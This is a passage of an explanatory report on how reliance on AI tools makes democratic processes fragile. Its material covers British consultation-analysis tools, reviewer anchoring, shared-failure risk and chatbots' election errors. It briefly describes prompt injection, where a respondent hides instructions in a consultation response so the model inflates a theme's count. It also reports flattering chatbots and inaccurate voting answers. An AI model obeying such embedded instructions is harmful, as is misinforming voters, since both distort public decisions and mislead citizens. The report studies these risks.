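# Over-reliance on AI in democratic processes: how dependence creates fragility, and the safeguards proposed

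## What reliance on AI political analysis is, and how it can make public decisions fragile

AI political analysis is the use of artificial intelligence to summarise, classify, explain or check material that public decisions or votes depend on. A ministry may use it to sort thousands of replies to a consultation, and a voter may ask it what a party's tax plan would cost. A citizens' assembly may use it to draft a statement its members can accept, and a fact-checker may use it to find claims worth checking. Much of this work now uses large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary prose. Many researchers who worry about the practice accept that the tools are useful, but they are concerned about what happens to public decisions when a tool stops working, makes mistakes or changes, and the people who relied on it can no longer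 do the work another way.

### From a citizen's comment to a decision

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish the proposal, take public comments, and answer the significant ones when it issues the final text, according to the regulatory law blog Notice & Comment. A comment therefore passes through five steps: someone writes it, officials summarise it with the others, they weigh it, a person or board with authority decides, and the agency explains the outcome. AI is used in most of these steps, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

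AI is useful for writing to public agencies. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applied a statistical detector to complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The detector flagged 1.5 per cent of complaints before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and 17.7 per cent by August 2024. The earlier figure is its rate of false alarms. A complaint written with AI help is still a real complaint, but organised campaigns are harder to interpret. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for much of greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story,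 does not fully support its headline, because it is unclear how the campaign used AI and the board also faced a federal threat of legal action.

Agencies have most to gain from using AI to summarise public comments. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that agencies already use AI on the thousands of comments some proposals attract, work that contractors used to do, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool for this, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. British ministries also have such tools. Summarising can also involve weighing the comments, because whoever groups 10,000 of them under twelve themes decides which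 objections a minister will see as separate. The campaign group Public Citizen lists other ways agencies could use AI, including choosing subjects for new rules, drafting the text and replying to comments, though officials still make the formal decision.

On the last step, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through a commercial detector of AI writing. Four of the ten sources showed significant signs of AI writing by 2026, up from near zero in 2021. But the sample from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed none. The study therefore gives no evidence that AI helps explain American rules to the public, though it may.

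Figures for the scale of use need similar care. The US government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the rise over a year as 105 per cent, while Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) gives it as 70 per cent, because the two start from different totals for 2024. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of these uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and the list covers every kind of AI, most visibly data analytics, text identification and chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of survey respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source.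 Of those who use chatbots for news, 34 per cent ask for summaries and 33 per cent ask whether a source is reliable, so some people already use chatbots to help decide which other sources to believe.

### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

Relying on a system means acting on its output. Over-reliance means relying on it more than is justified by its accuracy or by the user's ability to check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude. For example, an official who is short of time may pass on a model's output despite distrusting it. One common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance.

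Researchers can measure over-reliance when every answer is either right or wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives three signs of it: users accept suggestions more often than the system is right, accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or give up their own correct answers for wrong suggestions more readily than they give up wrong answers for correct ones. Suppose a tool labels 100 comments and gets 90 right. An official who accepts 98 of the labels has accepted at least eight errors. A summary of public opinion can't be scored this way, because every sentence can be true while an important objection is missing. The ability to check therefore belongs in the definition alongside accuracy.

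Dependence, unlike reliance, means that a task can no longer be done adequately, or in time, without a particular system. Suppose two ministries each receive 50,000 replies and have twelve weeks, or 60 working days, to report. Both use the same tool and check it with the same care. One still has 20 analysts who can each read and code 100 replies a day, so it could do the whole job by hand in 25 days. The other has kept only four, who would need 125 days. Both ministries rely on the tool, but only the second depends on it. This doesn't necessarily mean the second is over-relying, if the tool is accurate and the checks are sound, whereas the first would be over-relying if its analysts approved every summary unread. Timing also matters, because if the tool failed on day 40, even 20 analysts starting from nothing would finish a week late.

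Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish single misjudgements from a settled habit of substituting the machine's judgement for one's own. They argue that either can arise without the other and that each can contribute to the other.

### The fragility argument

The argument that such reliance makes public decisions fragile starts from the claim that only a few AI systems do the analysis. Most countries cannot train a leading model. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, identifies three points at which a supplier or a foreign state can restrict access: the chips, the cloud services that run the models, and the models themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, weaken the claim that only a few systems do the analysis but do not refute it.

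Another part of the argument is that many people and institutions use the same few systems. Ibrahim and colleagues point to infrastructure, healthcare and public safety, where several organisations may buy the same product and so share its flaws. The product is then a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Buying from different suppliers helps only to the extent that their models fail on different cases, and researchers have measured how often they fail on the same ones.

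The remaining premise is that human alternatives to AI lapse as contracts end, posts disappear, and the staff who stay get less practice. The evidence for this premise is thinner. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work on lost skills in healthcare, problem-solving and civic engagement, but that work does not show that officials who once read consultation replies have lost the ability to do so.

If all three premises hold, one failure affects many decisions at once. In a hypothetical example, ten agencies each run a 5 per cent risk, in a given year, that their tool misreads an important class of comments. If they use ten unrelated tools, the chance that at least one agency goes wrong is about 40 per cent, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. If they share one tool that errs for all of them or none, both chances are 5 per cent. The average number of agencies in error is half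 an agency a year in both cases, so a test of average accuracy will not reveal that sharing a tool makes bad years rarer but much worse.

A shared failure is also hard to notice. When agencies use the same tool, its mistake appears in all their results and looks like agreement, whereas an odd result from one agency working separately would stand out. The failure is hard to repair if the people who could redo the work have left. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have built it in. That is a single opinion, but Barnett (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *The Closing Window*: the more a country's economy, army and daily life depend on AI, the greater the visible losses if its government one day tries to restrain AI development.

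The argument leaves open how often failures occur, and of what kind. Four matter most:

- **Unavailability:** the system stops, or its users lose access to it, through a technical fault, a commercial dispute or a political order.
- **Shared error:** the same mistake appears wherever people use the system. Correlated errors, mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases, do similar damage.
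- **Steering:** whoever controls the system changes what it favours, refuses or leaves out.
- **Loss of human skill:** people lose the ability to do the work, or to judge it, through lack of practice.

An outage is obvious, but shared error and steering can look like normal output, and lost skill may not show until one of the other three failures occurs. A fallback, a prepared way to carry on when the usual system is unavailable, therefore deals with an outage but not with a mistake that nobody has spotted.

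### How the loop between citizens and government can break

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat these dangers as part of a wider account of government as a loop. Citizens send in demands and information, institutions turn them into decisions, and the decisions go back to the public in a form that people can understand, contest and use next time. The loop can break even if each AI output is harmless on its own. In their example, a comment process checks identity so strictly that a real person is behind every submission. Officials have long taken fluency and careful argument as signs of effort. Once everyone writes with AI, those qualities no longer indicate effort, and officials misread the public even though nobody has cheated.

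The draft lists seven ways AI can make public decisions fragile. Agencies may be overwhelmed by easily produced submissions, fact-checkers may fall behind easily produced falsehoods, flattering chatbots may harden opinions, oversight bodies may be unable to reconstruct how a decision was made, and governments that need less of their citizens' labour may listen to them less. The other two, belief homogenisation and normative centralisation, are the most directly related to dependence on AI.

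Belief homogenisation, in which people's views become more alike, starts in training. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which pushes its output towards uncontroversial views. In some research, model-written text varied less in its ideas than human text, and in one experiment, people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its position. If officials, journalists and citizens all draft and summarise with similarly tuned models, they will keep defining problems in the same ways, and their agreement may come to reflect the models' shared tendencies more than shared evidence. A chatbot's slant is also harder for rivals to challenge than a newspaper's, because it appears in private conversations they don't see.

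These studies measured texts and individual opinions, so the claim that a whole country's debate will narrow is an inference from them. The authors also accept that companies have reason to build models that produce more varied ideas, especially for scientific research. They doubt that this incentive extends to government communications or legal work, where buyers prefer consistent, low-risk language.

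Normative centralisation is the transfer of authority over values from elected officials to model developers. A developer writes a constitution or model specification that sets out what the model should discuss, refuse and treat as legitimate, and a government that buys the model also gets those choices. The government may never recognise a default framing in a policy summary as outside influence, whereas it would know that someone was applying pressure if it lost its chips or cloud access. This influence can occur even when the model works as its developer intended.

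Governments can adjust a model with standing instructions or further training, or run an open-weight model of their own, so the authors expect the problem mainly where a buyer lacks the skill or mandate to do so. Even capable buyers tend to keep the default product, and someone must still decide whose values the model should reflect. Civil servants also bring their values to the summaries they write, but a minister can question them and a parliamentary committee can summon them.

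### Added capacity and the record of adaptation

The argument so far assumes competent human analysis as the baseline, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, give reasons to doubt that it ever existed at the scale democracies need. A citizens' assembly typically seats 50 to 200 people. Public hearings favour those with time and confidence, and agencies struggle to extract much from masses of often duplicated comments. A model can read each additional contribution at very little cost, and often the realistic alternative is that nobody reads the replies. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, reports that Helsinki used AI to synthesise more than 70,000 responses from young people on the city budget, and that Cambridge City Council halved its manual processing time on a consultation. Human judgement is also uneven. Guzman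 Piedrahita and colleagues concede that a caseworker may act on intuition and record no reasons.

This is a strong argument for using AI. A city that could never have read 70,000 replies loses no ability by giving them to a model, though it may become dependent on the model if it starts to plan consultations of that size because the model can handle them. A fallback need not cover every reply. Ten analysts working at the pace assumed earlier could read a random sample of 1,000 replies in a day, enough to estimate the share of respondents holding a common view to within about three percentage points. But the sample would probably miss rare arguments. A point made by 14 people in 70,000 has roughly an 18 per cent chance of appearing in it, so sampling would not work for an agency with a legal duty to answer every significant comment.

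Enríquez and colleagues warn that citizens who let a model form their opinions may reason less well for themselves. They want AI to support discussion without reaching conclusions on anyone's behalf. They say their evidence in AI's favour comes from carefully designed settings. They also cite research in which model-written summaries under-represented minority views and changed with the order of the input. If many governments used the same tool, they would all share such flaws.

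A broader objection is that societies will adapt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues associate it with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that complex societies adjust better through countless local decisions than through central design. Institutions worked out new procedures and forms of oversight after the printing press and the internet arrived, and changing norms, markets and habits of trust may absorb AI in the same way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years for an adjustment that used to take decades, and that AI may damage societies' ability to adjust. For the second point they draw on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that AI development which concentrates wealth also erodes the political and organisational strength that self-correction requires. They rightly make this point conditional, because it is a forecast about political economy.

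In political analysis, adaptation needs people who can go back to the sources and find out where an account went wrong. Staff at the Californian air regulator tried to do this when the flood of emails made them suspicious. They wrote to a small number of the supposed senders, and five answered. Two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. The agency said that five replies were too few for a firm conclusion.

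## AI analysis of public consultations in the British government

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Civil servants spend hundreds of thousands of hours on the responses, or departments pay contractors to read them. Two AI tools now do part of this work. The Incubator, an engineering team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult for use across government. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). The department published the tool's results in *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

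Officials check the output of both tools, so the published tests are also evidence about how well such checks work. The tools find most of the common points in a set of replies, but it is much less clear whether people can still judge a tool's answer independently after seeing it.

### How the tools find and assign themes

Both tools automate thematic analysis, which social researchers use to turn free text into counts. Researchers read a sample of responses, often 100 to 200, and list the recurring points, or themes. They then mark the themes in each remaining response and count how often each theme appears.

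According to DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record from May 2025, the Consult tool's language model first adds background to the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. The model labels each response as for or against the proposal, batches the responses by that label, and lists the themes in each batch. It then merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Policy officials add, remove, split or merge themes until they are satisfied. The model then assigns the approved themes to every response. Reviewers can look at each response beside its assigned themes and change which ones apply.

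CAT works similarly but repeats the steps to reduce chance errors. The model reads the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and a further step merges the resulting lists of themes. CAT also picks out what the Department for Transport calls "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and amend the list of themes. Several models then decide by majority vote whether each approved theme appears in each response. Officials can check these assignments but don't have to.

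Consult and CAT use models from different suppliers, so a fault at one company need not stop both. In May 2025 Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud, while version 1.0 of CAT used Google's Gemini models. According to the *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) from Nesta, a British innovation charity, Consult's developers say they can change its model, and they were testing alternatives in 2025. But CAT's developers had to rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests each time they changed or upgraded the model, so a replacement brought in during an outage would be untested at first.

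### The F1 score

Thematic analysis has no answer key. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a complaint about rail fares concerns cost, fairness or both. Evaluators therefore compare a tool's choices with a person's, usually by means of the F1 score. The score combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

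F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

In an example from the Incubator for AI, a reviewer marks a response with themes A and C, and Consult marks it with A alone. Consult's only theme is correct, so precision is 1. It found one of the reviewer's two themes, so recall is 1/2. F1 is therefore 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3. Evaluators average the F1 scores across responses. The result is the same if the tool and the reviewer swap places, so evaluators can also use it to compare two people.

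An average of this kind can stay almost perfect even if a tool misses a rare argument entirely. Suppose the tool's only mistake is that it always misses a theme that appears in 1 per cent of responses. If each of those responses also contains one other theme, each scores 2/3, and the overall average falls only from 1 to 0.997.

### The Work and Pensions evaluation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions tested Consult on its consultation about health and disability benefits, to help decide whether to use the tool on all the replies. The test involved 125 reviewers and covered 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked the themes Consult had assigned to each of 17,000 answers. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the list of themes, and in the second phase one reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 answers.

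In the single review, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of answers, and the F1 score between tool and reviewer was 0.816. In the double review, the two reviewers chose identical themes for 65 per cent of answers, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because reviewers saw Consult's answer in both phases. Two reviewers who start from the same answer will often agree with it more than they agree with each other. If each keeps it 73 per cent of the time, and they make their changes independently, both will keep it about 53 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases they match only if they happen to make the same change. A mediocre tool could produce the same pattern if its mistakes were plausible enough for reviewers to accept most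 of them. A sound baseline would need two people who had never seen the tool's answer. The comparison is also between two different batches of answers, with feedback on the themes in between.

Consult was also tested on a separate set of replies to three questions on a campaign website. One asked what losing the Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for the respondent or someone they cared for. In the double review, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 between the reviewers. In the single review, its score against the reviewer was about 0.86. The Incubator for AI took both results as a sign that Consult matches, and may surpass, the usual agreement between people. But only the double review compared reviewers with each other, and Consult scored slightly lower there.

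Reviewers saw Consult's answer both times, so seeing it cannot by itself explain the rise. A better list of themes, different reviewers or looser standards might. Reviewers in the double review often overruled Consult, which is evidence against the idea that people simply approve its answers. If changes to the list did cause most of the improvement, the officials who approve themes affect the result far more than those who check individual assignments.

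Reviewers in the main test spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer and finished 78 per cent of answers within a minute. They spent more time on longer answers. Those reviewed in under five seconds averaged 14 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 70. Nineteen seconds is enough to read a short answer and check whether the themes Consult had ticked fit, but it leaves little time to search the list for a theme that Consult missed. Even so, reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, which means many were doing more than confirming Consult's choices.

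The reviewers' changes had little effect on the ranking of common themes. Among the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the answers to a question, the average theme moved half a place and only four moved more than two. Scores were almost the same for respondents who reported a disability (0.819) and those who did not (0.815). This is reassuring, but the test could not reveal a bias that reviewers shared with the tool or accepted from it.

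The evaluation gives less assurance about points missing from the list of themes. In the single review, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers "None of the above", meaning they made a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this low rate as evidence that the list omitted no common theme, although it still amounts to about 3,200 answers.

People have to find the points missing from the list used to sort responses, because Consult is poor at it. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers the Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, in which both the tool and the reviewers could mark a response "Other" when its point was not on the list. Reviewers did so 793 times and Consult 47 times. The officials later decided that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of these points, and that they should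 have trusted it more and changed it less. They may have been right about that list, but officials who apply the lesson to the next consultation will be less inclined to question a list that does have a gap.

### What changes when people work blind

CAT's evaluators used two designs, and comparing them gives the best evidence here on whether a tool's answer influences the people who check it. In the blind design, people analysed about 9,100 responses across 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. In the live pilots, officials saw CAT's output and amended it, and the evaluators compared the original with the amended version. The pilots tested the lists of themes on 32 questions, but tested the assignment of themes on only 720 responses to seven questions.

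| Measure | People worked blind | People amended CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of themes | 75% | 90% |
| Precision of themes | 50% | 91% |
| Recall of assignments | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision of assignments | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F1 score for assignments | 0.75 | 0.93 |

(The F1 scores are averages over single responses, so they do not follow directly from the precision and recall in the rows above.)

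Anchoring, in which seeing an answer first influences a person's later judgement, is an obvious explanation for the gap, and the Department for Transport itself names it as a risk. The results fit this explanation, since recall hardly differs between the two designs while precision differs a great deal. People who worked blind had not chosen an average of 29 per cent of the themes CAT assigned to a response, whereas people who saw CAT's choices rejected about 4 per cent. If the live questions had simply been easier, CAT would probably have missed noticeably fewer themes as well.

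The evaluation also has two questions on which researchers measured how well people agreed with each other as well as with CAT. Here the measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most themes are absent from most responses, so even two careless readers would agree on most of the blanks. On a question from a call for ideas about national transport strategy, CAT and a researcher who worked blind agreed on 89 per cent of decisions. Chance would have produced about 72.5 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.60. Two researchers who coded the same question separately reached 0.77. On the other question, from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, researchers amended CAT's output instead of working blind. Kappa was 0.75 between researchers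 and 0.92 between CAT and researchers. CAT therefore agreed with researchers less than they agreed with each other when they worked blind, but more when they could see its answer.

Anchoring would produce this result, but each comparison used 50 responses, and the questions were very different. One drew suggestions from the British public, and the other drew answers in Ukrainian that government translators had put into English. Later improvements to CAT probably didn't cause this result, since the Kharkiv survey was its first live pilot, but they may have helped with the lists of themes in later consultations.

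The transport strategy has theme lists from both the blind test and the live pilot, so the two can be compared within one exercise. CAT found 64, 78 and 82 per cent of the researchers' themes on the three questions they analysed blind, and 84 per cent across the 19 questions in the pilot. This gap in recall is smaller than the one in the headline figures. Precision ranged from 54 to 67 per cent in the blind test and reached 89 per cent in the pilot, where officials kept many themes of a kind that researchers working alone had not listed.

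They may have had good reason to. An official given a finished list may ask only whether each theme is defensible, while a researcher working blind asks which themes best describe the material. Many lists can pass the easier test, and an official can approve one without being biased by it. The methods of measurement also differed. In the blind test, another language model decided whether two themes matched, and it could make mistakes. For eight of the 11 blind questions, a theme assignment counted as correct only if at least two of three annotators had made it, so CAT lost marks for themes that one careful annotator had noticed and the other two had missed.

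The department's account of its blind data suggests that people may go easy on a colleague's finished work much as they do on a machine's. To save time on two of the transport strategy questions, the two researchers each coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Their agreement score was 0.99, against a kappa of 0.77 when they had coded separately. However, the department does not specify whether 0.99 is a kappa or a simple rate of agreement, and the simple rate had already been 0.97 when they coded separately. The check also covered only about 20 responses per question.

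Anchoring or leniency, or both, probably explains much of the gap. An experiment could separate them by having three groups of officials assign themes to the same responses. One group would work blind, one would see the tool's real output, and one would see output with deliberate mistakes. If officials accepted labels that the blind group considered plainly wrong, the cause would be anchoring or inattention rather than reasonable leniency. Neither the Incubator nor the transport department reports such an experiment.

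The blind results are more informative about quality than the live ones, and some of them favour the tool. On the eight questions with three annotators, most of them recruited online, CAT agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a multi-rater version of kappa. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently from scratch, and a senior adviser set the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the two advisers, according to DSIT. The advisers made procedural slips, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 responses, while Consult made none.

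### The Independent Water Commission and the 83 per cent

In 2025 an independent commission reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, and the government afterwards decided to abolish Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator. The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the review in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time.

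These two percentages come from tests of unequal difficulty. When the two groups of people disagreed on a response, Consult counted as right if it matched either group, while the disagreement counted against the people.

The figures for each group separately are lower. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of responses, according to *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's evaluations page. If those are the rates for the two groups, Consult matched both groups at once on about 50 per cent of responses (64 + 69 − 83). The people can then be given the same easier test, which counts a match with either of two others. The first group matched either Consult or the other group on about 69 per cent of responses (64 + 55 − 50), and the second did so on about 74 per cent (69 + 55 − 50). Consult's 83 per cent is still the highest, but its lead shrinks from 28 points to between 9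 and 14. Even that lead partly reflects the design of the test, because both groups started from Consult's suggestions, as in the Work and Pensions evaluation.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, including 1,605 through the official website and 48,345 through four campaigns. Two of the campaigns used forms that did not fit the official questions, so the commission considered their 4,146 responses separately. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one. This makes sense because a list of themes would oversimplify the evidence in these documents, and reading them keeps experts in practice at working with sources. But it also meant that an expert was more likely to read an organisation's full submission than an individual's.

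People could not have checked every answer in 22 hours. At the Work and Pensions reviewers' pace of 19 seconds an answer, they would have checked about 4,200, and many respondents had answered several questions.

### How many responses people should read

CAT's developers have a method for deciding how many responses officials should read before they approve a list of themes. They simulated 200,000 consultations of different sizes, with different numbers of themes, and recorded how often a random sample of responses contained at least 95 per cent of the themes. Officials get a starting sample size from a statistical model fitted to the results. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, where each theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses and no response contains more than five themes, the recommended sample is 120. If officials find themes that CAT missed, they should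 keep reading until they find no new ones. On average, users reported spending 160 minutes on every 100 responses.

A rough calculation supports the number. If themes occur independently, 111 responses are enough for a 95 per cent chance that all 15 appear at least once. The required sample size depends heavily on how common the themes are, as the Department for Transport acknowledges. If each theme appeared in only 1 per cent of responses, the sample would need about 565 responses. The reader may also fail to recognise a theme that does appear in the sample.

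A sample this small will usually miss rare points, so finding them depends mostly on CAT. Officials can judge the golden insights that CAT proposes, but they are unlikely to notice one it has missed. CAT's 90 per cent recall for golden insights in the live pilots may be too high, because officials could add only those they happened to come across. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the 100 per cent recall of main themes in the consultation on driving test bookings, which had about 25,600 responses per question. That figure means that officials added no main themes.

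Once the list of themes is settled, the Department for Transport considers it optional to formally check which themes were assigned to each response. It reasons that people choose whether to reply to a consultation, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. Its guidance is to prefer phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact figures. The department thinks officials' time is better spent getting the themes right and reading responses closely when they write the report.

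This is a sensible division of labour for broad conclusions, but assignment errors are not always spread evenly. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. After officials corrected the assignments, theme A had 250 and theme B had 329, so the most common view changed. More than half of the assignments they removed on that question were for theme A. Even a modest random check, which election officials also use to audit machine counts, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem with theme A.

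CAT's own statistics are unlikely to reveal such a problem. Its developers hoped that the probabilities the model gave to its answers would flag doubtful assignments, but these were close to certainty in every case they tested, including ones that people judged wrong. CAT also gives a confidence interval for how common each theme is, but this only shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of respondents, not the chance that the model has misclassified responses. If CAT assigns a theme too often, 25,000 responses will still produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

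### Conscientious consideration, public concerns and the 2027 rollout

English courts require a public body that consults to take the responses conscientiously into account when it decides, a rule known as the fourth Gunning principle, after a 1985 case. DSIT acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response, and it was working on them with government lawyers in 2025. Ministers have long relied on officials' summaries, so the duty can hardly require a minister to read every response. It is harder to say whether a department has considered an argument if a model filed it under a broad theme and no official read it. An F1 score does not settle this, because it measures whether labels agree, and a correct label may omit the reason the response was worth considering. Legislators and regulators have begun to write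 separate rules on human oversight of AI.

The departments and institute that built the tools also ran most of these evaluations. But in 2025 Nesta, with the Incubator's cooperation, asked 144 outsiders, in 18 small groups, to discuss Consult after learning how it works. Two-thirds agreed that it would benefit consultations. Forty-five per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29 per cent thought the opposite. Eighty-five per cent considered human oversight a necessary safeguard, and participants wanted more checking for more important decisions. Some wanted reassurance that officials would keep the skills they need to oversee the tool, and many groups were uneasy about using a model from an American company.

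Their most persistent worry was manipulation, which still concerned more than three-quarters of them after they had heard the developers' plans, according to Nesta. One form is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions for the model in a consultation response, for example to count a theme more often. The Department for Transport was still testing CAT against such attacks when it published its evaluation.

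Neither department strictly depends on its tool yet, because officials and contractors can still do the work by hand, though more slowly and at greater cost. The transport department estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and the government hopes that Consult will eventually save 75,000 days of work a year. Departments could become dependent if they give up the staff and contractors who used to do that work. For now, officials get some practice at reading responses. When DSIT used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read all of them to write the report, according to the Incubator for AI.

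In September 2026 Consult was not taking on new consultations. The team was testing it on a small number of live ones and planned a wider rollout in 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. That rollout would expose many departments to the same flaws. A blind check in each consultation would take little time compared with what Consult saves. At the pace of the advisers in DSIT's early test, one official could label 200 answers in two hours or less before seeing Consult's labels.

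## Chatbots as advisers to voters and as fact-checkers

Voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot usually have only its answer to go on, whereas civil servants checking an AI summary of a consultation have the original responses, some colleagues and an agreed procedure. Voters may also be asking because the ballot is hard to research. The November 2026 elections in the United States were the first midterms since chatbots came into wide use, and several groups tested chatbots' answers beforehand.

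### How many voters used chatbots

Shortly before the midterms, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8 per cent of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. Of the 427 respondents who did so, 76 per cent wanted candidates' positions, 71 per cent wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (Fingerlakes1.com, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). About 6 per cent of all adults were therefore using a chatbot to check election claims, and about 3 per cent were using one for suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

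Other surveys produced higher figures. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post article, reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had used AI to look up election information. That wording seems broader than Pew's, since it covers AI in general and isn't limited to one year's elections. Many people also see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, though seeing a summary doesn't mean relying on it.

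Few of these voters depend on a chatbot, because election offices, newspapers and campaigns still publish the same information. Voters rely on chatbots most where other sources are scarce. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) used them for minor races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes a Baltimore voter who had spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot. With Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, he took one hour, which included checking some of the links.

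Chatbots also have the least information about minor races. The political scientist Yamil Velez told the Times that the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In one conversation that NPR reported, ChatGPT described the incumbent senator's record on immigration in some detail but found little from her challenger. It rightly did not guess at the challenger's views, but the voter still learned much more about one candidate than the other.

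### Wrong dates, missing candidates and invented races

Wrong information about voting procedure can lead people to lose their vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test, which Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. It covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people type. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

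Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the research used Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR. The non-profit replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar answers. The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

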